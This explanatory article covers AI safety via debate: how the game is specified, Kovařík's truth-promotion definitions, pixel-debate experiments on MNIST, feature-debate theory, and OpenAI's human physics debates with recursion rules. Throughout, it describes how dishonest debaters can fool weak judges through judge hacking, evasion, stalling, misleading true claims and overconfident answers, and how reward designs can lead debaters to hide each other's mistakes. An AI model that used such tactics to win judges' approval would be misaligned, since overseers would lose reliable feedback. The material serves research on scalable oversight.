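# How to run an AI debate in practice: specifying the game around a question and getting a useful answer from the result

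## The parts of a debate game and two unanswered questions

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, usually a person who knows less than they do. The judge decides which debater argued better, and this verdict determines each debater's reward. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give reliable feedback to AI systems whose work exceeds their supervisors' ability to assess it.

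Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They started from a common way of training AI systems, in which people judge what a system does. Their approval becomes a reward, a number that training pushes the system to increase. This works for a simulated robot's backflip, which is hard to program but easy to recognise. It fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so they wanted a second AI system to point out the flaw. Since the criticism can also be mistaken, the first system can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point simple enough for the human judge to settle.

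Their basic game has five parts. Both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss. The debaters learn by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and improves from the results, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with Go and chess. Ideally, this training ends near a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own.

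Whether debate produces honest answers depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who lies will lose to one who exposes the lie, and at equilibrium both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues present the claim as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. OpenAI's plain-language account, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. It also notes that debate supplies a training signal for complicated goals but does not guarantee that a model will keep to those goals in unfamiliar conditions, and that human judges may be too biased or not clever enough to give good verdicts.

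### Alaska or Bali

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday and an AI system answers "Alaska". Checking this answer directly takes a lot of work, because the person would have to find out how far away Alaska is, what the trip costs, what the beaches and weather are like, and which language people speak there. Even with all the facts, it is unclear how many points out of ten to deduct for the cold, or how to weigh it against the convenience of English.

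The game theorist Vojtěch Kovařík used this example in 2019 to explain what a rival answer adds. If another debater proposes Bali, the debaters no longer have to score the beaches, because Bali's are plainly better than Alaska's. They can also skip whatever doesn't affect the choice, perhaps the language, and discuss what does.

A first comparison can still mislead. In Irving and colleagues' example, Bali sounds warmer and the judge is ready to choose it. Alice, who proposed Alaska, then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the two destinations. All the possible arguments and replies form a tree, and a debate is a single path through it. A path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur can learn something about which of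 two good Go players is better by watching them play one game. The strength of this evidence depends on the debaters' skill. If Bob had not known about the expedited service, the judge would have ruled out Bali for a reason that does not hold.

### What Kovařík found missing

In July 2019, Kovařík listed the main open problems around debate. The first was what a debate actually looks like, which he split into two parts. Someone who wants to use the method must know what "holding a debate game around a question" means, in enough detail to build the game, and how to use that game to get useful answers to the question. According to Kovařík, the 2018 paper gave some examples of the game but much less guidance on how to use it.

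It makes sense to keep the two parts separate, because a team can specify every rule, run the debate smoothly and get a transcript and a winner, but still not have an answer that anyone should act on. The verdict only ranks two candidate answers, both of which may be poor.

Kovařík also set this practical problem apart from the question whether truth wins. A debater does best by making the most convincing arguments, which need not be the true ones, and by picking the most convincing answer, which need not be correct. Political debates and mathematical proofs show how far settings can differ in this respect. (His remaining open problem was cost: if debate is much less efficient than other ways of getting answers, people may not adopt it.)

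In practice the separation is not complete, because the details of the game affect who wins. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without such a text it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. An experiment on whether truth wins therefore tests only one particular game, and its result may not carry over to a game with different rules.

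### Seven choices

Anyone who builds a debate has to specify its parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a formal list of most of them: the question and its legal answers, the language, the permitted arguments, the stopping condition, the check that the judge may carry out, and the payoffs. The designer also has to decide who the judge is and what happens to the verdict. The table shows all of these choices for the basic 2018 game and for a later design from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

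| Choice | Basic game of Irving and colleagues | Design of Elasky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the question | Any question with a fairly short answer, such as whether to interview a job applicant | A programming problem or a grid puzzle, with one solution for the judge to assess |
| Who picks the answers | Each debater picks its own, and both may pick the same | A proposer writes the solution; a critic agrees or disagrees with it |
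| Allowed moves | Short statements | Speeches about the solution, with no change of position |
| Turn order and stopping | Alternating turns up to a limit | Two rounds in which both speak at once |
| The judge | A person who sees the whole debate and follows written instructions | A weaker language model that sees the problem, the solution and the transcript |
| Rewards | One side's win is the other's loss | No training; both sides can win and both can lose |
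| Use of the outcome | A training signal | A label that marks the solution as correct or incorrect |

The form of the question limits what a verdict can settle. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting one answer establishes the other. On an open question such as the holiday, the verdict only ranks the two places the debaters named. Irving and colleagues also consider answers too long for a judge to read, such as a 100-page summary of the evidence on quantitative easing, with the debaters revealing extracts during the debate. A robot that acts in the world would need a separate debate for each action.

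Theory and experiment have often differed on how debaters get their answers. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues lets debaters argue for whatever they like, so nobody has to lie, but in their own experiments they made one debater honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. Assigning sides makes measurement simple, since the experimenter knows in advance who ought to win, but it leaves out the step in which a debater decides what to claim. A proposer-critic debate, the format in the table's right-hand column, restores that step. Elasky and colleagues consider its critic closer to a verifier than to an advocate because it is free to agree with the proposer.

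Software can enforce only some of the rules about moves. Kovařík and Carey point out that a program can block a debater from repeating a sentence word for word, but only a judge can tell when someone has rephrased an old point. Limiting the length of statements also helps with security. Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a person into doing something dangerous, and a longer attempt gives the opponent time to expose it. A debater who changes answers also loses under their rules. For example, Alice loses if she first answers Alaska, then responds to her opponent's proposal of Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!"

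Whoever speaks last can make bold claims that the other side can't answer. Designers can reduce this advantage by having both sides speak at once, or by holding the debate twice with the order reversed. In the simple model that Kovařík and Carey analyse, if reversing the order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Some recent designs are very short. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares two games. In the first, Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob responds. In the second, Alice also gets a rebuttal. It is uncertain how much such details matter. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) found no significant effect from the number of turns, or from whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or alternately. But they used only 100 questions from a set of school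 arithmetic problems, and they suspect that the problems were too easy for extra turns to help.

People usually give the stopping rule too little thought. In the holiday example, the debate ends when one debater resigns because it sees no way to change the judge's mind. If the debate had ended as soon as the judge felt ready to decide, the judge would have chosen Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

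The designer of a debate has to specify who the judge is, what it can see and what it has to decide. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. The judge may see everything the debaters see, or only what they choose to reveal. Kovařík and Carey give their judge one check of its own at the end, such as comparing the menus of two restaurants. The instructions in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper amount to rewarding the debater "who said the most useful true thing", which leaves a lot to interpretation. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, treat the rule for choosing a winner from the arguments as a mathematical design problem in its own right.

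Well-meant changes to the rewards, which look like the easiest of the seven parts, can do real damage. Kovařík and Carey warn that if both debaters are rewarded whenever both answers look good, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other's mistakes. In a numerical example Kovařík gave in 2020, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carries a 10 percent risk of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but does better to stay silent if both sides lose whenever the judge is confused. Irving and colleagues note that under a plain win-or-lose reward, a debater who is behind may gamble on a misleading argument, because a narrow defeat is scored the same as a heavy one. Having the judge give graded scores could discourage this, but would make the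 judge's job harder.

To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, experimenters need a comparison without one. They usually use consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Michael and colleagues with introducing it in 2023. In many experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Debate beats this version fairly regularly, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy, in which the adviser picks its own answer, is a fairer test of the opponent's contribution, but present models mostly choose the truth when left alone. On a sample of school arithmetic problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose to argue for the correct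 answer over 90 percent of the time, so a judge could have scored very well by believing everything it said, without providing any supervision.

### Three uses of an outcome

On how to get answers out of the game, Kovařík described three applications.

One use of debate is to verify an answer that somebody already has, perhaps a best guess or the output of a system that nobody understands. Two debaters can argue over whether the answer is right. Another method is to generate many rival answers and hold a debate between each of them and the original. If the original loses any of these debates, it is rejected, and the transcript shows what was wrong with it. In both cases the verdict is used when the decision is made, so a debate has to be held every time.

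Debate can also supply a training signal for a system meant to answer a whole class of questions. The results of debates between promising answers determine which answers training reinforces. Kovařík counted AlphaZero as an existing example, in which the moves are the answers and the rest of the game is the debate. He also built a small prototype that trained an image classifier without access to the true labels. The debates can stop once training is over. Irving and colleagues say that in their own game, it is enough at test time for the debaters to state their answers. The quality of those answers then depends on whether the habits learned in training persist when no opponent is arguing back.

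Finally, debate can give strong AI systems an incentive to answer well. Suppose two systems can already answer a hard question. Before they answer, the user tells both that the one whose answer wins a debate will receive a reward. If the systems care about the reward and expect a competent judge, each should offer an answer that can survive the debate, and they may well offer the same one. The user can then adopt either answer without knowing who won, because the debate and the reward serve only to shape the initial answers. In 2019 Kovařík knew of no existing example of debate being used this way.

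Using debate as an incentive and using it as a training signal are closely related, and a system might well debate itself privately to prepare for a public debate. Kovařík separated the two because in the incentive case a human commissions and judges a debate over a single question, whereas training runs through many questions with mostly automatic verdicts. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make a broader distinction across all of scalable oversight, between methods that make honesty the best policy during training and methods that catch a model's false statements while it is in use.

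### When the truth is the best choice

All three uses need the true answer to be the best one to defend. Kovařík made this precise by treating the choice of an answer as a game of its own. Two players each choose one of the possible answers without seeing the other's choice. The player whose answer would win a debate between the two, if both sides argued as well as they could, gets 1, and the other gets −1. If they choose the same answer, both get 0. He calls a debate truth-promoting if this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose the true answer.

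Counting how many debates the truth wins does not always measure the same thing. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers. The true answer beats 98 of its 99 rivals, so it wins about 99 percent of its debates, but it loses to one false answer, F, which also beats every other answer. A player who always picks F draws when the opponent picks F and wins otherwise, so the only equilibrium is for both players to always pick F. Well-trained debaters would therefore give the false answer every time, despite the truth's high win rate.

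Conversely, suppose the judge is erratic, and the true answer wins only 51 percent of its debates against each of the 99 rivals. That slight edge over every rival is enough to make the truth the only equilibrium choice.

Sometimes no single answer beats all the others. If the truth beats A, A beats B, B beats the truth, and all three beat the other 97 answers, then the players do best by choosing among the three at random. For such cases, Kovařík defined a truth-promotion likelihood, the probability of getting the correct answer from an equilibrium strategy picked at random, which is one third in this example.

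Later definitions loosen or tighten the standard. Kovařík and Carey allow for nearly correct answers by asking how far the winning answer can be from the truth when both sides play optimally, either in the worst case or on average. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions of a given kind. Li, Xun and colleagues set a stricter standard than equilibrium in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Their protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does.

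All of these describe optimal play, which experiments can only approximate. Even the basic payoff table requires running strong debaters on every pair of answers. In his image experiments, Kovařík lacked the computing power to measure the truth-promotion likelihood rigorously, so he reported how often the honest debater won instead.

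## Debating which digit an image shows

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues built their first debate game around images. They also had no AI debaters smarter than a human judge, so they simulated that advantage by giving the debaters information the judge lacked. Both debaters see the whole image, while the judge sees only the few pixels they choose to reveal.

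The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. In one example from Irving and colleagues, the image shows a 5. Bob honestly says it is a 5, and Alice claims it is a 6. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has six. Both may reveal only pixels in the digit's strokes, not the background. Alice picks pixels along the curve at the bottom, where a 5 can look like a 6. Bob replies with pixels in the top right corner, which most 6s leave empty. After the last pixel, the judge compares only its scores for 5 and 6, and Bob wins because 5 scores higher.

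The judge is a small neural network trained before any debate took place. It was trained to name the digit in labelled images with all but six randomly chosen stroke pixels hidden, and reached 59.4 percent accuracy. A second judge, trained on four pixels, reached 48.2 percent. Irving and colleagues then froze both networks. They thought training the judge alongside the debaters would make a particularly bad test, because that would require knowing the right answers during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

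The debaters are untrained and choose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a game by playing out many possible continuations. Before each move, the program runs 10,000 playouts and has the judge score the final position of each. A bonus for less-tried pixels helps spread the playouts across the available ones, and the program then plays the pixel it visited most often. Since the search can query the real judge freely, the results describe debaters that can predict exactly what will convince the judge.

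### Committing to a lie

Irving and colleagues ran the game in two versions. In one, the liar has to name a false digit before the first pixel is revealed and stick to it. In the other, the liar doesn't name a digit and wins if the judge believes any wrong one. This liar can start by making a 5 look like a 6, then switch to an 8 when the honest debater's pixels rule out the 6.

To simulate the committed liar, the experimenters played nine games on every image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. A judge who picked labels at random would therefore be right 10 percent of the time, not 50. Counting the liar's best game also rewards lucky searches, so they averaged three runs of each game to reduce this noise. Without the averaging, the honest debater's win rate was about one percentage point lower.

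| Pixels shown | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins against an uncommitted liar | Honest debater wins against a committed liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% (51.0% moving first, 68.4% moving second) | 85.2% (83.8% moving first, 86.7% moving second) |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% (67.4% moving first, 81.5% moving second) | 88.9% (87.4% moving first, 90.4% moving second) |

Under the commitment rule, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. Most of the four-pixel gain depended on that rule. Irving and colleagues connect this to why short debates can work, which is that a debater who declares the argument in advance leaves fewer lines of argument to cover.

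Their intuition for the overall result is that an image usually contains more convincing pixels for the truth than for a lie. Six pixels, half chosen by an honest player and half by a malicious one, can therefore be much better evidence than six random ones. On random pixels the judge's mistakes were scattered, but successful lies in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. This pattern is probably a side effect of the ban on background pixels. An honest debater could otherwise refute an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have ink.

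### The 2019 replication

Kovařík and colleagues rebuilt the game in 2019 and got similar results, but they had less computing power and tested the stronger debaters on only 100 images, compared with 10,000 in the original. They also varied the strength of the debaters and the length of the debate. The honest player won more often in debates of ten pixels than in debates of four or six.

Kovařík and colleagues varied the debaters' strength by changing the number of playouts before each move, from none (random moves) to 100,000. Moving second gave weak debaters a very large advantage, but most of it disappeared as the search grew stronger. They concluded that being able to react to the opponent is not decisive in this game, and suspected that the second player benefits mainly because it has fewer moves left to consider, which makes its search easier. The original results only partly fit this,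 since the honest player still did 14 to 17 points better moving second against an uncommitted liar, even with 10,000 playouts.

The honest player won somewhat less often when the digits were replaced with Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. A picture of a coat has far more non-black pixels than a handwritten 7, so each debater has roughly ten times as many moves to consider, and the same amount of search covers less of the game.

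Their main practical contribution was the training prototype mentioned earlier, a network that sees the full image and learns to name the digit from debates. Training repeats the same few steps:

1. The network looks at an image and guesses a label, for example 7.
2. Two debaters play the six-pixel game over that image. One defends the 7, and the other, who has not committed to any digit, tries to make the judge believe something else.
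3. If the 7 wins, the network's weights shift towards answering 7 for that image. If it loses, they do not.

Training was stable, and final accuracy was considerably higher than the honest player's win rate in the debates the network learned from, probably because some of the judge's errors cancelled out over many images.

This is a tiny but complete example of debate as a training signal, though it is weaker evidence that arguing with an opponent helps. The debaters used only 100 playouts per move because computing power was limited, and Kovařík and colleagues expected this to give about the same result as training on debates with random moves. The training also still depended indirectly on the true labels, since the judge had learned from them before the debates began.

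### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey's "feature debate" is a mathematical model similar to the pixel game. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. In the pixel game, the features would be the pixels.

Both debaters know every feature. They first give their answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, at the same time, and then take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. The judge starts with correct probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly on each revealed value, but it doesn't account for the debaters selecting features to persuade it. If its final estimate of the answer is *b*, the first debater receives |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, and the second receives the negative of that amount. Each debater therefore wants the judge's estimate to be close to its own answer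 and far from the other's.

Suppose the question is whether three lamps are all on. Each lamp is on with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the judge initially gives a probability of 1/8 that all three are on. They are all on, so the true answer is 1. If each debater may reveal two features, the honest one shows two lit lamps, which raises the judge's probability to 1/4 and then to 1/2. The opponent reveals facts unrelated to the lamps, which leave it at 1/2. An opponent who answered 1/2 therefore beats the honest debater, who answered 1. If each debater may reveal three features, the honest one can show all three lamps and wins.

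Kovařík and Carey prove that this holds generally. If the answer depends on no more features than one debater can reveal, the most persuasive answer is the true one, because either debater can reveal every relevant feature alone. With just one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows in the worst case, and one half on average.

The average case comes from asking instead whether the number of lit lamps is odd. As long as one lamp remains hidden, the judge cannot do better than 1/2, and both debaters do best by answering 1/2, which is always wrong. A small change to the judge's expectations makes this worse. If it expects lamps to be rarely on, it assumes after each move that all the hidden ones are off. Each lit lamp a debater reveals then switches the judge from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other, and the debater who speaks last wins.

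An honest debater can also lose to stalling. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. At first, neither affects the judge's estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In a harsher version, the honest debater needs several facts to answer a single objection, so the judge may run out of patience before the answer is complete.

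Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. The order of speaking makes no difference, and there is exactly one best answer to give. Both debaters should start with their strongest facts. If they do, the judge can stop early, once the losing side's remaining facts are too weak to change the winner.

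That best answer can still be wrong. Suppose the odds start even, one side has two facts that multiply them by 8 and by 2, and the other has three facts that each divide them by 4. After each side presents one fact, the odds are 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 percent. After two each, they are even. The judge reaches the right figure, 20 percent, only after hearing the third opposing fact. The error in a short debate depends on how much evidence each side has not yet presented. Ending early hurts a side with many moderate arguments more than a side with a few strong ones.

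Kovařík and Carey also consider debates that reveal a feature gradually, one binary digit at a time, as someone might learn a person's city before the street. If each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, the debate becomes roughly accurate long before the judge knows everything. The error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* limits how much the answer can vary. This bound is *L*/8 after nine rounds and *L*/16 after sixteen.

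These results show that whether truth wins depends on how many facts determine the answer and how those facts combine. They also explain the earlier warning about large changes in the payoffs when the speaking order is reversed. When both sides argue perfectly but give different answers, the second speaker gains exactly the distance between those answers. In the 2019 replication, however, the second player's advantage came largely from weak search, so a gap between the two orders may just mean that the debaters are not yet good enough.

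### Comparing debate with a lone adviser

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, so it doesn't show whether the opponent contributed anything or whether any strong player choosing the pixels would have helped. The judge had also been trained on random pixels, and its training didn't account for two rivals selecting them. A 2026 follow-up addressed both points.

The experiment divides each image into 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them. A proposer says which digit the image shows, and an opponent that also sees the whole image tries to undermine the judge's belief in that answer. Neither side is assigned the correct answer to defend. The proposer names whichever digit will score best with the judge, so the experiment can measure how often its answer is correct (proposer accuracy) separately from judge accuracy. In consultancy, the proposer picks all four cells.

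The experimenters used digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They also made a harder "whitened" version of each set, processed so that a simple linear classifier can do no better than chance. In principle, four cells give the judge enough information, because a helper who picked them to support the answer of a network that saw the full image could bring the judge to 99.2 percent accuracy on ordinary digits.

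The first results concern a frozen judge trained on random cells, as in 2018, with players who search the game perfectly.

| Images | Judge accuracy, four random cells | Judge's scores averaged over every choice of four cells | Proposer accuracy, consultancy | Proposer accuracy, four-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
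| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate beats consultancy on all six sets, by about 5 to 23 points. That lead is less impressive beside the third column, where someone who can see the whole image runs the weak judge on every possible set of four cells and takes the answer with the highest average score. This method uses no argument and no clever choice of evidence. On ordinary digits, averaging alone raises accuracy from 60.6 to 93.5 percent, and debate adds less than two points. On both sets of photographs, debate does worse than averaging.

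To find out why, the experimenters varied how hard the players optimised. They used a quantilizer, a player that picks at random from its best few moves instead of always taking the best one. Play is perfect when the list holds only one move and random when it holds every move, and with random play both debate and consultancy give the same answers as the averaged judge. As the lone adviser in consultancy grew stronger, accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points, depending on the images. Debate's accuracy changed little, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting point. Even at the player strength where debate did best, with both players equally strong, it beat the averaged judge by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six image sets.

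A strong adviser on its own finds the rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. This is called judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. An opponent who controls half the cells makes those combinations hard to reach. This benefit is real but smaller than the one in the original theory, where argument between strong debaters lets a weak judge settle questions far beyond its own ability.

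### Judges that learn from the debates

If debate mainly protects a gullible judge, its advantage should shrink once the judge is less gullible. The experimenters tested this by training judges during play. At every step, the players find their best moves against the current judge, and the judge then adjusts towards the true label. Irving and colleagues avoided this training because it needs the correct answers, which also makes it impossible for questions that people cannot check. It still suits a test of the theory, because the theory assumes a judge whose only weakness is limited computation.

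With trained judges who could see the proposer's answer, consultancy reached 94.4 percent accuracy on digits. Debates with two turns, in which each player reveals two cells at once, reached between 93.3 and 94.1 percent, and debates with four single-cell turns reached 88 to 89 percent. The experimenters could not clearly explain why the longer debates did worse. No form of debate meaningfully beat consultancy on the other images either, although every method searched the same number of possibilities.

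The best judging policy was mostly to believe the proposer. This works because training penalises the judge for trusting a false claim that the visible cells could have disproved, so a proposer facing such a judge usually does best by naming the true digit. Hiding which player had revealed each cell made little difference to judges who could see the proposer's answer, but it lowered the accuracy of judges who could not from 92.3 to 87.0 percent in two-turn debates.

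Two of the findings are useful for designing debate games in any medium. The first is that an opponent that must name its own answer straight after the proposer, and may choose the same one, often does. The payoffs are then zero whatever happens next, so neither side gains by revealing one cell rather than another. The accuracy of judges who saw only the revealed cells fell to about 58 percent on digits, no better than with random evidence, even though the proposer's answer was still right in 89 to 94 percent of games. This matters little to a team that only wants the answer, but it makes the transcript useless to a team that wants to check the answer. Having the opponent name its answer only after all four cells were visible brought judge accuracy back up to 87.8 percent in two-turn debates.

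The other finding is that, in one design, proposer accuracy dropped when the judge learned only to rate whether the proposer's claim was correct, instead of saying which of the ten digits the image showed. Accuracy fell to about 10 percent, the level of guessing, in ten of thirteen versions, and never rose above 20.4 percent. Meanwhile the judge's training error decreased steadily, so a team watching only that number would have thought training was going well.

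Honest players do tend to beat liars at the 2018 pixel game, but much of the rise in accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent may be because a handful of random pixels is a poor baseline. The 2026 result is also limited, because the judges were very small networks and half of their scarce evidence came from a player trying to confuse them. Images are unusual in that random evidence mostly points to the truth. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question about it, so averaging would be a much weaker alternative to debate there.

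### Pixels cannot lie

A revealed pixel always shows its true colour, so a dishonest debater can choose misleading pixels but cannot invent them. Kovařík and Carey likewise assume that debaters in feature debate cannot lie about the features they reveal. They justify this by supposing that the opponent would point out any false statement and the judge would check and punish it. That is reasonable for a single feature that the judge can look up, but much less obvious for a claim that takes an hour to check or that the judge lacks the background to understand.

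Debaters who can only reveal pixels also cannot state a conclusion or give a reason, and no pixel can contradict an earlier one. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to the success of debate. A debater who says that a brown patch is a dog's ear is committed to that claim, and the opponent can look for something that doesn't fit it. A true account of the image should be easier to keep consistent than a false one, and a single broad claim can convey as much as many pixels.

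The 2026 experimenters tried adding the smallest possible language by letting the player send the judge one bit with each cell, a 0 or a 1 with no meaning fixed in advance. The players mostly used the bits to repeat which answer the proposer had given, which the judge already knew, and accuracy barely changed. Arguments may be of little use to a judge who is short of evidence. They should help more when the judge has the evidence but cannot work through it, which is not the situation in the pixel game.

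Irving and colleagues had already sketched a richer game in 2018, in which people play the two debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. They can say anything, including lies, and draw rectangles to show which part of the photograph they mean. Each debater may reveal one pixel during the debate, and only the revealed pixels are guaranteed to be accurate. Because people may prefer to be honest, a random draw decides which debater has to lie.

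In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left, and then Alice reveals that pixel. One pixel is enough because the threat of revealing it deters false claims about all the others. If Alice misstates a colour, Bob can immediately prove her wrong by revealing that pixel, and if he doesn't, he effectively concedes that she is right.

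Irving and colleagues played this game informally at OpenAI, and the honest player tended to win. Inventing a detailed lie on the spot is hard for a person, so to keep the game fair they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information.

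## Debates between people at OpenAI, and the rules added to stop evasion

Debaters who argue in words can dodge a question, change what a term means or arrange true statements so that they mislead. A team at OpenAI encountered all of these tactics when it tested debate with human debaters in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work in *Writeup*. They reasoned that if a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. Rules that reward the physicist for being honest might also work for training an AI system that knows more than its judges.

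The experimenters assigned the sides. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Both knew more physics than the judge. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

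Good questions were hard to find. The team needed questions that attentive judges often got wrong, but that the debaters could answer because they understood the problem. A puzzle about a slinky was unsuitable because nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation for what the spring does, even though videos show it clearly. Other puzzles turned out to have a second answer that could reasonably be defended. The team later added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge and decided what the wording meant without seeing the debate.

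### Why free-form debate failed

At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers hired through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare these judges with people who had seen no arguments, and with people who had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, and the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably.

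After that, the team dropped the statistical comparisons and aimed for judges to find the correct answer within ten minutes more than 90 percent of the time. A small but significant improvement over a baseline would not have been enough, because in theory, debate gives honesty a large, systematic advantage.

Dishonest debaters avoided losing mainly by being evasive. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent pretended not to know what "the density varying" meant and replied with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides ended up repeating their most compelling points.

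More careful reading would not have solved this. In an interview on Filan's AI safety research podcast (2021), Beth Barnes described a judge listening to two physicists discuss a problem the judge does not understand. Each says the other has made a mistake. The physicists know which supposed mistake to look into, but the judge has no way of knowing.

### Narrowing the debate to one claim

To stop evasion, the team added recursion, a rule that narrows the debate to one disputed claim at a time. In each round, both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims, then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the debaters reach a depth limit or have nothing left to dispute. The judge then picks the winner of the last round, who wins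 the whole debate.

Recursion also limits how much the judge has to read. Each argument and each set of objections is limited to 250 characters, and the judge needs the earlier rounds only for context. The team had also noticed that a debater who set the terms of the discussion first could leave the other merely attacking. Having both sides write at the same time fixes this.

The judge's verdict on one small claim is evidence about the whole argument only if the debaters would have challenged any other claim that was false. The instructions therefore told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and to accept whatever both debaters agreed on.

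Someone also has to choose which objection to pursue. In 2019, the team let the dishonest debater choose, as a deliberately harsh test. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that by late 2020 the team had considered picking at random between the two debaters' preferences. But a dishonest debater could then return to the same question whenever their preference was picked, and the debate might never end.

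They fixed this with recursion payments, under which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If neither debater wants to do this, the debate ends, and if both do, one is picked at random. An honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake lies can do this several times, because reaching the mistake wins the debate and earns back more points than they gave up. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, since a method that usually ends in a draw is unusable.

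### Better answers instead of true claims

Recursion made another trick possible, in which a debater makes several claims that are each true but together suggest a false conclusion, leaving the opponent with no false claim to pursue. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano add one more question to every round: which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round? The honest debater can steer the debate to this question and explain why the opponent's true claims do not support the opponent's answer.

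The team stopped asking judges whether a claim was true and instead asked which of two answers to a question was better. This also avoids disputes about what counts as true, such as the well-known one over whether "The King of France is bald" is false, since France has no king. A debater can now win with a hedged answer by showing that the opponent's confident answer is overconfident.

Probabilities need a different reward, though. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98 percent chance of being true, and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. In 98 of 100 such cases the claim is true, and the overconfident answer looks slightly better. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano instead use a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains about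 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, and finishes well behind.

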